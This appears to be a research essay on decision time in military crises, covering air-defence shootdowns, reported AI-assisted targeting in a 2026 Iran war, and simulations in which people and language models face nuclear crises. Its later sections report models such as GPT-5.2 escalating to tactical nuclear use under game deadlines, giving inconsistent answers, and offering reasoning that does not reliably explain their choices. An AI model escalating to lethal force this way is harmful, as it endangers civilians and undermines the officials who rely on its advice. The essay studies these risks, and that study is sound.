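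The Board recommended more human control, but it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths, so the automatic procedure worked well for its intended purpose.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, a crew near Tehran used a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range missile system, to shoot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. AIN (2020) reported that Iran's air-defence coordination centre had cleared the flight to depart.

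According to Janes's (2020) summary of Iran's first factual report, the error arose because the crew did not realign the system with north after moving it. DW gives the resulting misalignment as 107 degrees, and Iran later put it at 105. The crew read the direction on the screen correctly, but the misalignment made a plane coming from the airport to the southeast appear to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

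The crew tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it. The coordination centre had cleared the airliner four minutes earlier and might have noticed the mistake, but recordings indicate that it never received the message. The operator then fired, without permission according to Iranian officials. He appears to have fired a second missile after seeing that the first had not destroyed the plane, so a person apparently made the decision to fire both times.

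A Canadian forensic team put less of the blame on the operator in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. It argued that his commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, since the system had probably been running for about six hours. The team found no evidence of jamming and suggested that the message might have been lost because communications or staff were overloaded. Extra minutes would have helped the crew only if someone had received the message and replied.

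### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

An air-defence crew has to keep up with whatever is flying towards it, but an attacking air force can usually set its own pace, and AI-supported targeting lets it attack faster. The largest test of this so far is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

American officials have confirmed that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence. More specific claims come from unnamed people, who told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates, according to Anews' *US used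 AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

#### How many targets

US Central Command counted more than 1,000 targets on the first day and, as Vision of Humanity reports, more than 13,000 by 9 April. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* and the Bulgarian outlet Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* give totals from in between. Dividing each total by the number of days gives the average pace.

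| Point in the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Day 6 | Over 2,000 | About 330 |
| Third week | Over 6,000 | About 290–400 |
| 9 April (day 41) | Over 13,000 | About 320 |

The pace dropped sharply after the first day, probably partly because planners had prepared the opening target list in advance. The Washington Post's sources described Maven proposing targets while the military was preparing for a possible attack, and a secondhand account on the website Hvylya mentions a Central Command database of thousands of potential targets. The first day's figure also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready.

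Outside analysts agree that the pace was exceptional. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days of Israel's bombardment of Gaza in 2023 involved about half as many targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, used the two militaries' published figures, so its comparison is not an independent count. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the number of targets alone cannot establish that the software caused the increase.

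#### How fast, and with how much checking

Evidence about the time from detection to strike is weaker, and none of the claims described here is a published measurement from the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or days "into seconds", according to DefenseScoop, but he did not name any systems. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has a commercial interest, talked of cutting the whole sequence from hours to seconds. NDTV wrote, without giving a source, that the sequence had fallen from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Some of these claims describe one step and others the entire process. Software may analyse an image in seconds while the approval, the flight and the attack still take hours.

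The official position is that people make the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". This does not show how closely soldiers check the software's suggestions. Working around the clock, a single team approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams would have 72 minutes. If officers had approved many of the targets before the war, they could have taken much longer.

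In 2024, unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

The best-known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Klare puts the deaths at over 170, mostly students, while The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* gives Iranian state media's figure of 165. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Money.bg, people familiar with the preliminary findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show a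 barrier between the school and a neighbouring military site since about 2017.

In that account, the information was wrong before any software used it, as with the misaligned radar near Tehran. The account does not establish whether Maven recommended the school. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But old coordinates could cause the same disaster in a slow, manual process. The argument against speed is that it gives people fewer chances to notice an outdated entry.

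In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early AI-supported targeting in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it, but the timing alone does not show that the software caused the rise, because other features of the campaign may also have changed.

### Whose decision time did it shorten?

Faster targeting may have left Iranian crews less time to fire a launcher and hide it, though it did not shorten the flight time of the missiles heading for Iran. The Washington Post, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, wrote that Maven and Claude were reducing Iran's ability to counterstrike. Any reduction was not decisive. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months into the war.

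The opening attack also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His death may give other governments another reason to delegate firing authority before a crisis begins.

The attackers were under less time pressure, at least at the start, because they chose when to begin and most of their strikes did not have to be made before an incoming missile landed. Software that prepares targets faster could have given officers longer to check each one, but the number of strikes suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to hit more targets. Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. If he is right, the attackers shortened their own decision time, and automation bias would make the remaining checks less useful. This is a plausible inference, but confirming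 it would require records of how long officers spent on each target.

The campaign could also change how leaders see the balance of power. Karp described a world of "have" and "have-not" countries, in which a system like Maven makes an adversary obsolete. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. A thousand targets in a day may therefore alarm a rival, or encourage the attacker, more than the results of the war justify.

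All of this evidence comes from tactical cases, mostly between unequal opponents. Iran had no comparable targeting network to use in response to the attack. The airliners over Hormuz and Tehran were unarmed, and the Patriot errors happened within one coalition. The closest case to an exchange of fire was the third Patriot incident, in which the battery's mistake led a pilot to attack, but there was no further escalation. Nobody has documented a clash between two highly automated forces of major powers, so flash war remains a theory. The air-defence cases are also a poor guide to how often such systems fail, because governments investigate disasters but not the many occasions when crews correctly hold their fire.

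### When the aircraft has no crew

Flying an aircraft without a crew can make its loss less likely to start a war. On 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets in response, then called off the attack. He said he stopped it ten minutes beforehand, after learning that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

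Trump's explanation is direct evidence that the drone's lack of a crew affected his decision. But leaders do not always give their real reasons, and he had often said he wanted to avoid another war in the Middle East. He also had about a day to decide. The drone was already lost, and waiting did not put other forces at immediate risk. American officials told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

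Events six months later are a useful but imperfect comparison. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed its bases, and protesters then stormed part of the American embassy compound in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. On the night Iran retaliated, its air defences shot down PS752. The same president and the same adversary went much further after an American died, although the embassy attack also raised the pressure to respond.

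Commanders may also be more willing to shoot at an uncrewed aircraft. The Iranian commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh said that an American patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying near the drone and that his forces had chosen not to fire at it. If other commanders reason the same way, drones could make shootdowns more common even if each one is less likely to lead to war. Trump's restraint in June 2019 also depended on having time to ask how many people would die, which a weapon programmed to return fire immediately would not have allowed.

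## Experiments with people and with language models

In June 2019 Trump had about a day to ask how many people an American strike would kill. Researchers can't rerun that decision with only ten minutes available, but they can put volunteers, officials or language models into an invented crisis and change one feature at a time. Few have varied how long participants have to decide. Most have varied who or what controls the weapons, how much players know about a rival's AI, or how threatening the situation sounds.

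### People in simulated crises

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist at a peace research institute in Hamburg, comes closest to the decision in Blair's timetable. The name is slang for the card that holds the president's identification codes. Participants play the US president and learn that missiles appear to be heading for the United States. They have about 15 minutes to respond. Advisers offer a few options for a nuclear strike, and participants can refuse them all. According to press accounts of early trials, about 90 per cent of 79 participants ordered a nuclear strike.

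That is a much higher rate than the record of real false alarms suggests. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors, as Petrov could in 1983, while participants had only the information in the simulation. Giving players a menu of strikes also implies that they are expected to choose one, and nobody dies if they do. To measure the effect of the deadline, researchers would have to compare these participants with others who saw the same attack but had longer to think. With 79 people in two nearly equal groups, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90 per cent to about 65, but would probably miss a smaller one.

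The RAND Corporation report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which China confronted the United States and its Asian allies. All of them had many autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is the nearest thing to an observed flash war, but it was a single game with rules the researchers wrote. They did not run the same crisis with slower, crewed forces for comparison.

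The CSIS crisis games were more reassuring. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias gave groups of players different information about how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI (*Algorithmic Stability*, 2024). This affected what players wanted to find out about the rival, but made little difference to how far they escalated. The two results are compatible because some of the RAND players' weapons could act by themselves, whereas the CSIS players mostly had to imagine AI giving better information to people who still made the decisions.

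Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and two colleagues put military officers, officials and academics from several countries through a simulated crisis. Some groups were able to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and many did. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that in one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack. The game varied cyber weapons, not AI or decision time, but it shows experienced people acting on an advantage they might soon lose.

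Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

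This order differs from the stages that Horowitz later proposed, in which people begin by overrating a new technology. The experiment cannot show which order is right because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they gained experience. If its result holds for soldiers, a short course on an AI system could lead operators to trust it more than they did before. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned in training to trust their software, although unlike the survey participants, they faced a possible missile attack.

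### A threat that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could gain from giving up its decision time. Schelling compared nuclear crises with a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage. Perimeter was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but here the machine would help a state keep what it had taken in a war it started.

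The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns the alliance not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft against his forces. All participants first read this vague warning, then a version in which Putin threatens to respond immediately with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries. Under human control, Putin would make the final decision. Under automated control, an AI system would launch the weapon if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

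Schwartz and Horowitz first tested this on 800 British citizens in September 2023. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation added to the threat's effect. Participants who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the human-controlled one. Under automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent under human control. The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more dangerous, support more defence spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly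 strengthen these reactions, possibly because they were already strong after any nuclear threat.

Participants in this survey read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would decide, which made the contrast as sharp as possible. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from two later experiments, one with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024 and one with 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. Each MP read both nuclear threats, in random order, so that the small sample would yield more information.

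Across the three experiments, the evidence that automation helps a threat was "somewhat inconsistent". In August 2026 the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg summarised an article by the two researchers in the online magazine War on the Rocks. According to the summary, when the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support backing down. If the MPs' figure is in percentage points, that is ten or eleven people. The researchers called the effect significant but moderate, because many participants did not change their position.

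The risk of an accidental launch also weakens an automated threat more than a human one. The target has to believe that giving way will keep it safe, and a machine might launch by mistake even if NATO stays behind the line. Suppose automation raises the chance of nuclear use from 50 to 62 per cent if NATO crosses the line, and the chance of an accidental launch from 5 to 10 per cent. Giving way then reduces the risk by 52 points, compared with 45 under human control, so the threat is only slightly stronger. If the chance of an accident also rose by 12 points, automation would add nothing to the threat. The public expected more accidents from an automated system but the MPs did not, which may make politicians easier to coerce in this way.

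Participants also knew from the scenario that the system was switched on. A real government would have to guess, and according to Fakti.bg, the researchers warned that a state might falsely claim to have such a system.

These experiments put no one under time pressure, but they suggest a motive for giving up decision time that is unrelated to faster missiles. Secure second-strike forces would not remove the temptation to automate a launch, because a state that had them might still do so to win a confrontation.

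### Early simulations with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. Language models ran invented countries, choosing from a list of diplomatic and military actions over several turns. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases a game ended in nuclear use. The 2024 study was an early warning against relying on language models for advice, but it is poor evidence about current ones because the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

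In the same year Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. It is the only study described here that compared people and models directly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be, and that the models' answers shifted with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues' summary is safer, because a model whose answers change with the wording has no fixed level of aggression to compare with a person's. The game had no nuclear options.

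In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) isolated the effect of one kind of deadline. He described five possible wars to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion within a month. He varied seven factors in each description, such as expected deaths and the chance of quick victory. Each factor had two levels, which made 128 versions of each war. He ran each version 100 times and collected 64,000 answers.

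High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. One of the seven factors was whether the "window of opportunity" was closing soon or would stay open for a year. This factor rarely made a significant difference by itself, and only in the scenarios about a pre-emptive war and a separatist island. It had more effect on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were more capable models.

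A closing window is a deadline of weeks or months, so it is closer to the motive for preventive war than to the seven minutes a president has to decide. But Chupilkin's method is also the right one for studying short deadlines, because he could change the window without changing anything else in the story.

### Did a deadline make the models more aggressive?

In 21 games, Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

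Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions described in words, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A first limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850. Once a game reached the nuclear steps, a random accident could make an action higher on the scale than the one the model had chosen.

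Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table gives each model's wins, excluding games against itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

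The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Its highest action typically scored 175 in games without a deadline, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them, and 900 in games with one. It used a tactical nuclear weapon in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude's highest action scored around 850 with or without a deadline. It lost more often with a deadline, mainly because its opponents' behaviour changed, which it failed to predict. Gemini's behaviour varied widely and changed moderately with the deadline.

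All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the deadline had made no difference, the probability of this would be about 3 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, most of which created stronger pressure towards nuclear war.

| Crisis | Turn limit | What the models read | GPT-5.2's highest actions |
|---|---|---|---|
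| Alliance test | None | Allies may defect if you look weak | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising power challenges a declining one | 175–450 |
| Mineral deposits | 15 | Whoever holds more territory at the end wins everything | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 | Each day of inaction strengthens the opponent | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 | Defeat destroys your government, so consider "all options" | 725–1,000 |
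| Fear of a first strike | 15 | The side that strikes first will probably survive | 950–1,000 |

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he thinks the consistency of the change points to the deadline. The games about minerals are his best evidence. Their story is less alarming than those of the other games with deadlines, and arguably less alarming than that of the alliance test, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of the minerals games it played. But that is only two games, and the winner-takes-all rule was introduced with the deadline.

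The first-strike games are weaker evidence that the deadline had an effect. Full nuclear war broke out three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, in the fourth turn of a game that could have lasted fifteen. GPT-5.2 reached it in the fifth turn of a first-strike game, when an accident turned a final warning into an attack. Neither model was about to run out of turns. Both had just been told that hesitation meant annihilation, so these cases look more like Schelling's reciprocal fear than the effect of a deadline. Only the third war began near the end of a game, in turn 19 of 20, when GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and another accident escalated them to an attack on cities.

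The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A losing model with one or two turns left could therefore win only by escalating sharply. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne found remarkable, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing territory.

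A deadline in this game also differs from a missile's arrival, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn and nothing that happens later counts. A president who launches at the last minute still has to expect the enemy's response. The models did not have less time or computation for each choice when there was a deadline, and they went through the same stages of reasoning in every turn with or without one. Payne therefore tested how models play when the game is about to end, but did not test what they do when they have less opportunity to think.

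In one recorded assessment, GPT-5.2 wrote that "the existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". This describes the danger sensibly, but a model's written reasons are not reliable evidence of what produced its choice, and the experiment failed to separate the effects of existential framing and time pressure.

The result matters to anyone testing a model before use, even if the story caused part of the change, because GPT-5.2 would have seemed overly cautious in a test with no deadline.

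### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, took a more controlled approach. In their benchmark, published in August 2026, models advise a government by choosing from a fixed list of responses. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In one, a rival has destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model can choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice, shuffled the order of the answers and put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

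The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Payne, by contrast, found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his games.

Part of this gap arises because the 95 per cent figure counts games with at least one nuclear strike, while the benchmark counts single decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions in each. If every decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about half of all games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably reflects the task. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a contest that rewarded escalation, while the benchmark had models advise on a single decision, with no winner.

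The benchmark does not compare short deadlines with long ones. The nearest test adds two sentences, one stating that the threat endangers the country's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.1 for GLM, both Chinese models, and by 4.2 for GPT-5.2. It did not change significantly for the other five.

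Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Alarming language barely changed its answers in the benchmark, which is weak evidence that the stories alone did not cause its large change in behavior in Payne's games. The approaching end of the game, or the rules for winning it, probably contributed. The comparison can't show more than that, because a multiple-choice question and a long contest differ in too many ways.

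Other changes, such as which country the models advised, had a larger effect than the alarming sentences. The average rate of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early and a good adviser might take that into account.

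The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This is a serious problem for anyone using such a model in a crisis, because hurried staff might ask only once. The inconsistency also weakens conclusions from Payne's tournament, where each result for a crisis and pair of opponents rests on very few games. Some of the differences between his crises might disappear if he ran each of them a hundred times.

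The fixed answers left out options that a real adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information or contacting the other side. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation. Those responses usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. A short deadline would first rule out asking for more information, so a test of time pressure would have to include that option.

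### What carries over to a real crisis

People and models resemble each other most in their response to nuclear threats, which is usually not to give way. After an explicit threat, 45 per cent of the British participants in the 2023 survey still supported crossing Putin's line, only nine points fewer than before. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after a nuclear action only 25 per cent of the time. But the threats made the British participants more cautious on average, whereas the models more often escalated in return. The scoring rules could explain this difference, since the models lost ground by holding back and the survey participants lost nothing.

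The evidence on deadlines is harder to compare. Most participants in the Nuclear Biscuit launched weapons when they had 15 minutes to decide, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when its games had a time limit. Officers and officials who had 15 minutes or less to respond to real alarms did not fire. The record of real alarms is too biased towards safe outcomes to prove that people withstand time pressure, but the contrast suggests that a simulation's results depend heavily on whether its rules or list of options encourage an attack.

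Players face no real consequences, which could distort the results in either direction. They may launch more readily than a president would because they know no one will die, but they are also less frightened and may think more clearly in the time available. More realistic simulations, such as Weiner and Kütt's virtual reality simulation, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Experiments can partly test whether ordinary people are good substitutes for leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which members of the public and elites took the same test. The effects pointed in the same direction in over 98 per cent of the pairs and did not differ in size in almost 90 per cent. But they also cite studies that found larger gaps on nuclear questions, which is why they recruited MPs. Even MPs have probably never received a missile warning, and it is much easier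 to say in a survey that one would back down than to abandon an ally.

Results from language models apply mainly when a government uses a similar model for a similar purpose. The benchmark is the better guide to how a model would respond to a staff officer asking for options, because it poses that kind of question. According to the benchmark paper, though, a working system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently. The model version may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. Both the model and the task differed, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

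### The missing experiment

An experiment on decision time would give people the same warning, advisers and options, and randomly assign them different amounts of time. One group might have five minutes and others ten, twenty or sixty. For some participants in each group the attack would be real, and for others it would be a false alarm that a careful check could expose. Researchers would count both launches on false alarms and failures to respond to real attacks, because a deadline could increase either error. They would also record which steps people skipped as time ran short, such as questioning advisers, requesting a second sensor or calling the other government.

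A useful experiment would vary whether the country's nuclear forces could survive an attack. If the theorists are right, a short deadline should cause many more mistaken launches when the forces are vulnerable, but only a few more when they are safe. Finding the same increase in both cases would suggest that haste itself impairs judgement, and that forces able to survive an attack, such as submarines, cannot solve the problem alone.

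Such a study is possible but needs many participants. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in launches from 90 to 80 per cent, researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group, or 800 for four different time limits. They could recruit 800 members of the public fairly easily, but would struggle to find 800 people who have served in a nuclear command post or advised a president. Groups also often make the real decisions, so each observation might require a whole team.

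Cost is a smaller obstacle with language models. Payne could run the same crisis hundreds of times with and without a turn limit. A footnote in his paper cites turn 40 of a game about resources, a crisis that ends after 15 turns elsewhere in the paper, which suggests his software can already run it both ways. Limiting how much a model may write before it answers would come closer than a turn limit to shortening its thinking time. Jensen and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for reasoning and answer together. Lowering that limit in steps would need no new scenarios.

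## Why a sudden shift in power could cause a war: models and their critics

A closing window of opportunity made some of Chupilkin's language models more likely to order an invasion. Political scientists have tried to work out when a rational government would react in the same way. They start from the fact that war is wasteful. If two governments agreed about who would probably win, they could divide whatever they were disputing roughly as a war would, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. Political scientists therefore try to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

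Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments may fight even when both would prefer some deal to war. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can make it keep its word. A rising state has this problem. It would like to promise its rival fair terms permanently in return for being left alone while it grows, but both governments know that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger.

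### A worked example

Suppose that two equally strong states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Either can go to war at the start of any period. The winner takes the prize in every remaining period, and fighting costs each side 0.1. One of the states, the laggard, is about to fall behind. If it fights in the first period, it has an even chance of winning all ten prizes:

**war now = 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9**

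Both governments expect the laggard's chance of winning to drop to 0.3 in the second period and stay there. To prevent a war, the rising state can let the laggard have the whole of the first prize. From the second period onwards, though, it will offer only what the laggard could get by fighting at the new odds:

**peace = 1 + (0.3 × 9 − 0.1) = 3.6**

The laggard therefore fights. War leaves the two states with a total of 9.8, whereas splitting every prize evenly would have given them 5 each. The laggard would accept an even split if it could count on the split lasting, but the rising state would abandon it in the second period.

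A smaller drop does not lead to war:

| Laggard's chance of winning from the second period | Value of peace | Value of war now | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.40 | 4.90 | Peace |
| 0.48 | 5.22 | 4.90 | Peace |
| 0.44 | 4.86 | 4.90 | War |
| 0.30 | 3.60 | 4.90 | War |

These figures use Fearon's rule that the rising state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand in each period. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considered the most that a rising state could credibly promise. After the drop to 0.3, the rising state could get 0.7 × 9 − 0.1 = 6.2 by fighting, so a promise to accept less would not be credible. The laggard could then count on no more than 2.8 from the last nine periods, or 3.8 in total, and would still fight.

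Powell concluded that only large and rapid shifts cause war in this way. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls by 0.02 in every period and reaches 0.32 in the last. It loses almost as much strength as before, but the rising state can now compensate it in each period, with 0.68 of the first prize, 0.64 of the second, and so on. The laggard never gains by fighting.

Fearon gave a general condition for an endless series of prizes. The laggard attacks if:

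**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the laggard's cost of war, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. If *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is again 0.1, a rise in the rising state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.56 is enough.

War comes easily under this condition partly because a single payment is trivial beside an endless series of prizes. Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a share *d* of every prize. Very patient states then go to war if:

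**increase in the rival's chance of winning > d/(1 − d)**

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the rival's chance of winning must jump by more than 11 percentage points to make starting a war worthwhile. If war destroys a third, the jump must exceed 50 points, which is impossible when the two sides start out equal. So if a war would be destructive enough, a rival's rise is never a good enough reason to start it, however fast the rival is rising.

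### When the laggard only suspects a shift

The laggard does not have to be certain. Suppose it thinks that its chance of winning may drop to 0.3 but may also stay at 0.5. Peace is worth 3.6 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. If the laggard puts the probability of the drop at *q*, it attacks when:

**3.6q + 5.4(1 − q) < 4.9**

This is true whenever *q* is above about 28 per cent. A weapons test that raised the laggard's estimate from 20 to 30 per cent would therefore push it into war, even if the weapon later turned out not to work. These numbers are invented, and no government is known to have calculated its risks this way.

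A real laggard also has choices that the example leaves out. It could build the same weapon, find a defence against it or look for allies. If it could be sure of restoring its odds to 0.5, it would spend up to 0.5 to do so rather than fight, which is five times what the war would cost it. This is a strong reason to expect arms races more often than preventive wars. But Powell notes that states may also fight because keeping up is too expensive. If the laggard had to spend more than 0.05 in each of the ten periods, it would again prefer war.

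### What a declining state fears

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more. He rejected the usual explanation, that the declining state expects its rival to attack later. In his model, war can occur even if neither side is greedy or misunderstands the other. A rising state therefore can't remove the risk of war just by convincing its rival that it doesn't want one.

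Fearon used the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders feared that this would threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thought this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he did not claim that it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He also cited the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

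One solution in the model is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength, which may benefit it if this prevents an attack. Fearon saw the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

Powell found that the same mechanism explains pre-emptive strikes. Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first, so its own chance of winning may drop from 60 to 40 per cent. By Powell's formula, that drop makes every peaceful deal unstable if war would destroy less than about a sixth of the prize. A state facing a missile that could quickly disarm it has the same problem as a state whose rival will have a new weapon next year, because both expect to be weaker if they wait.

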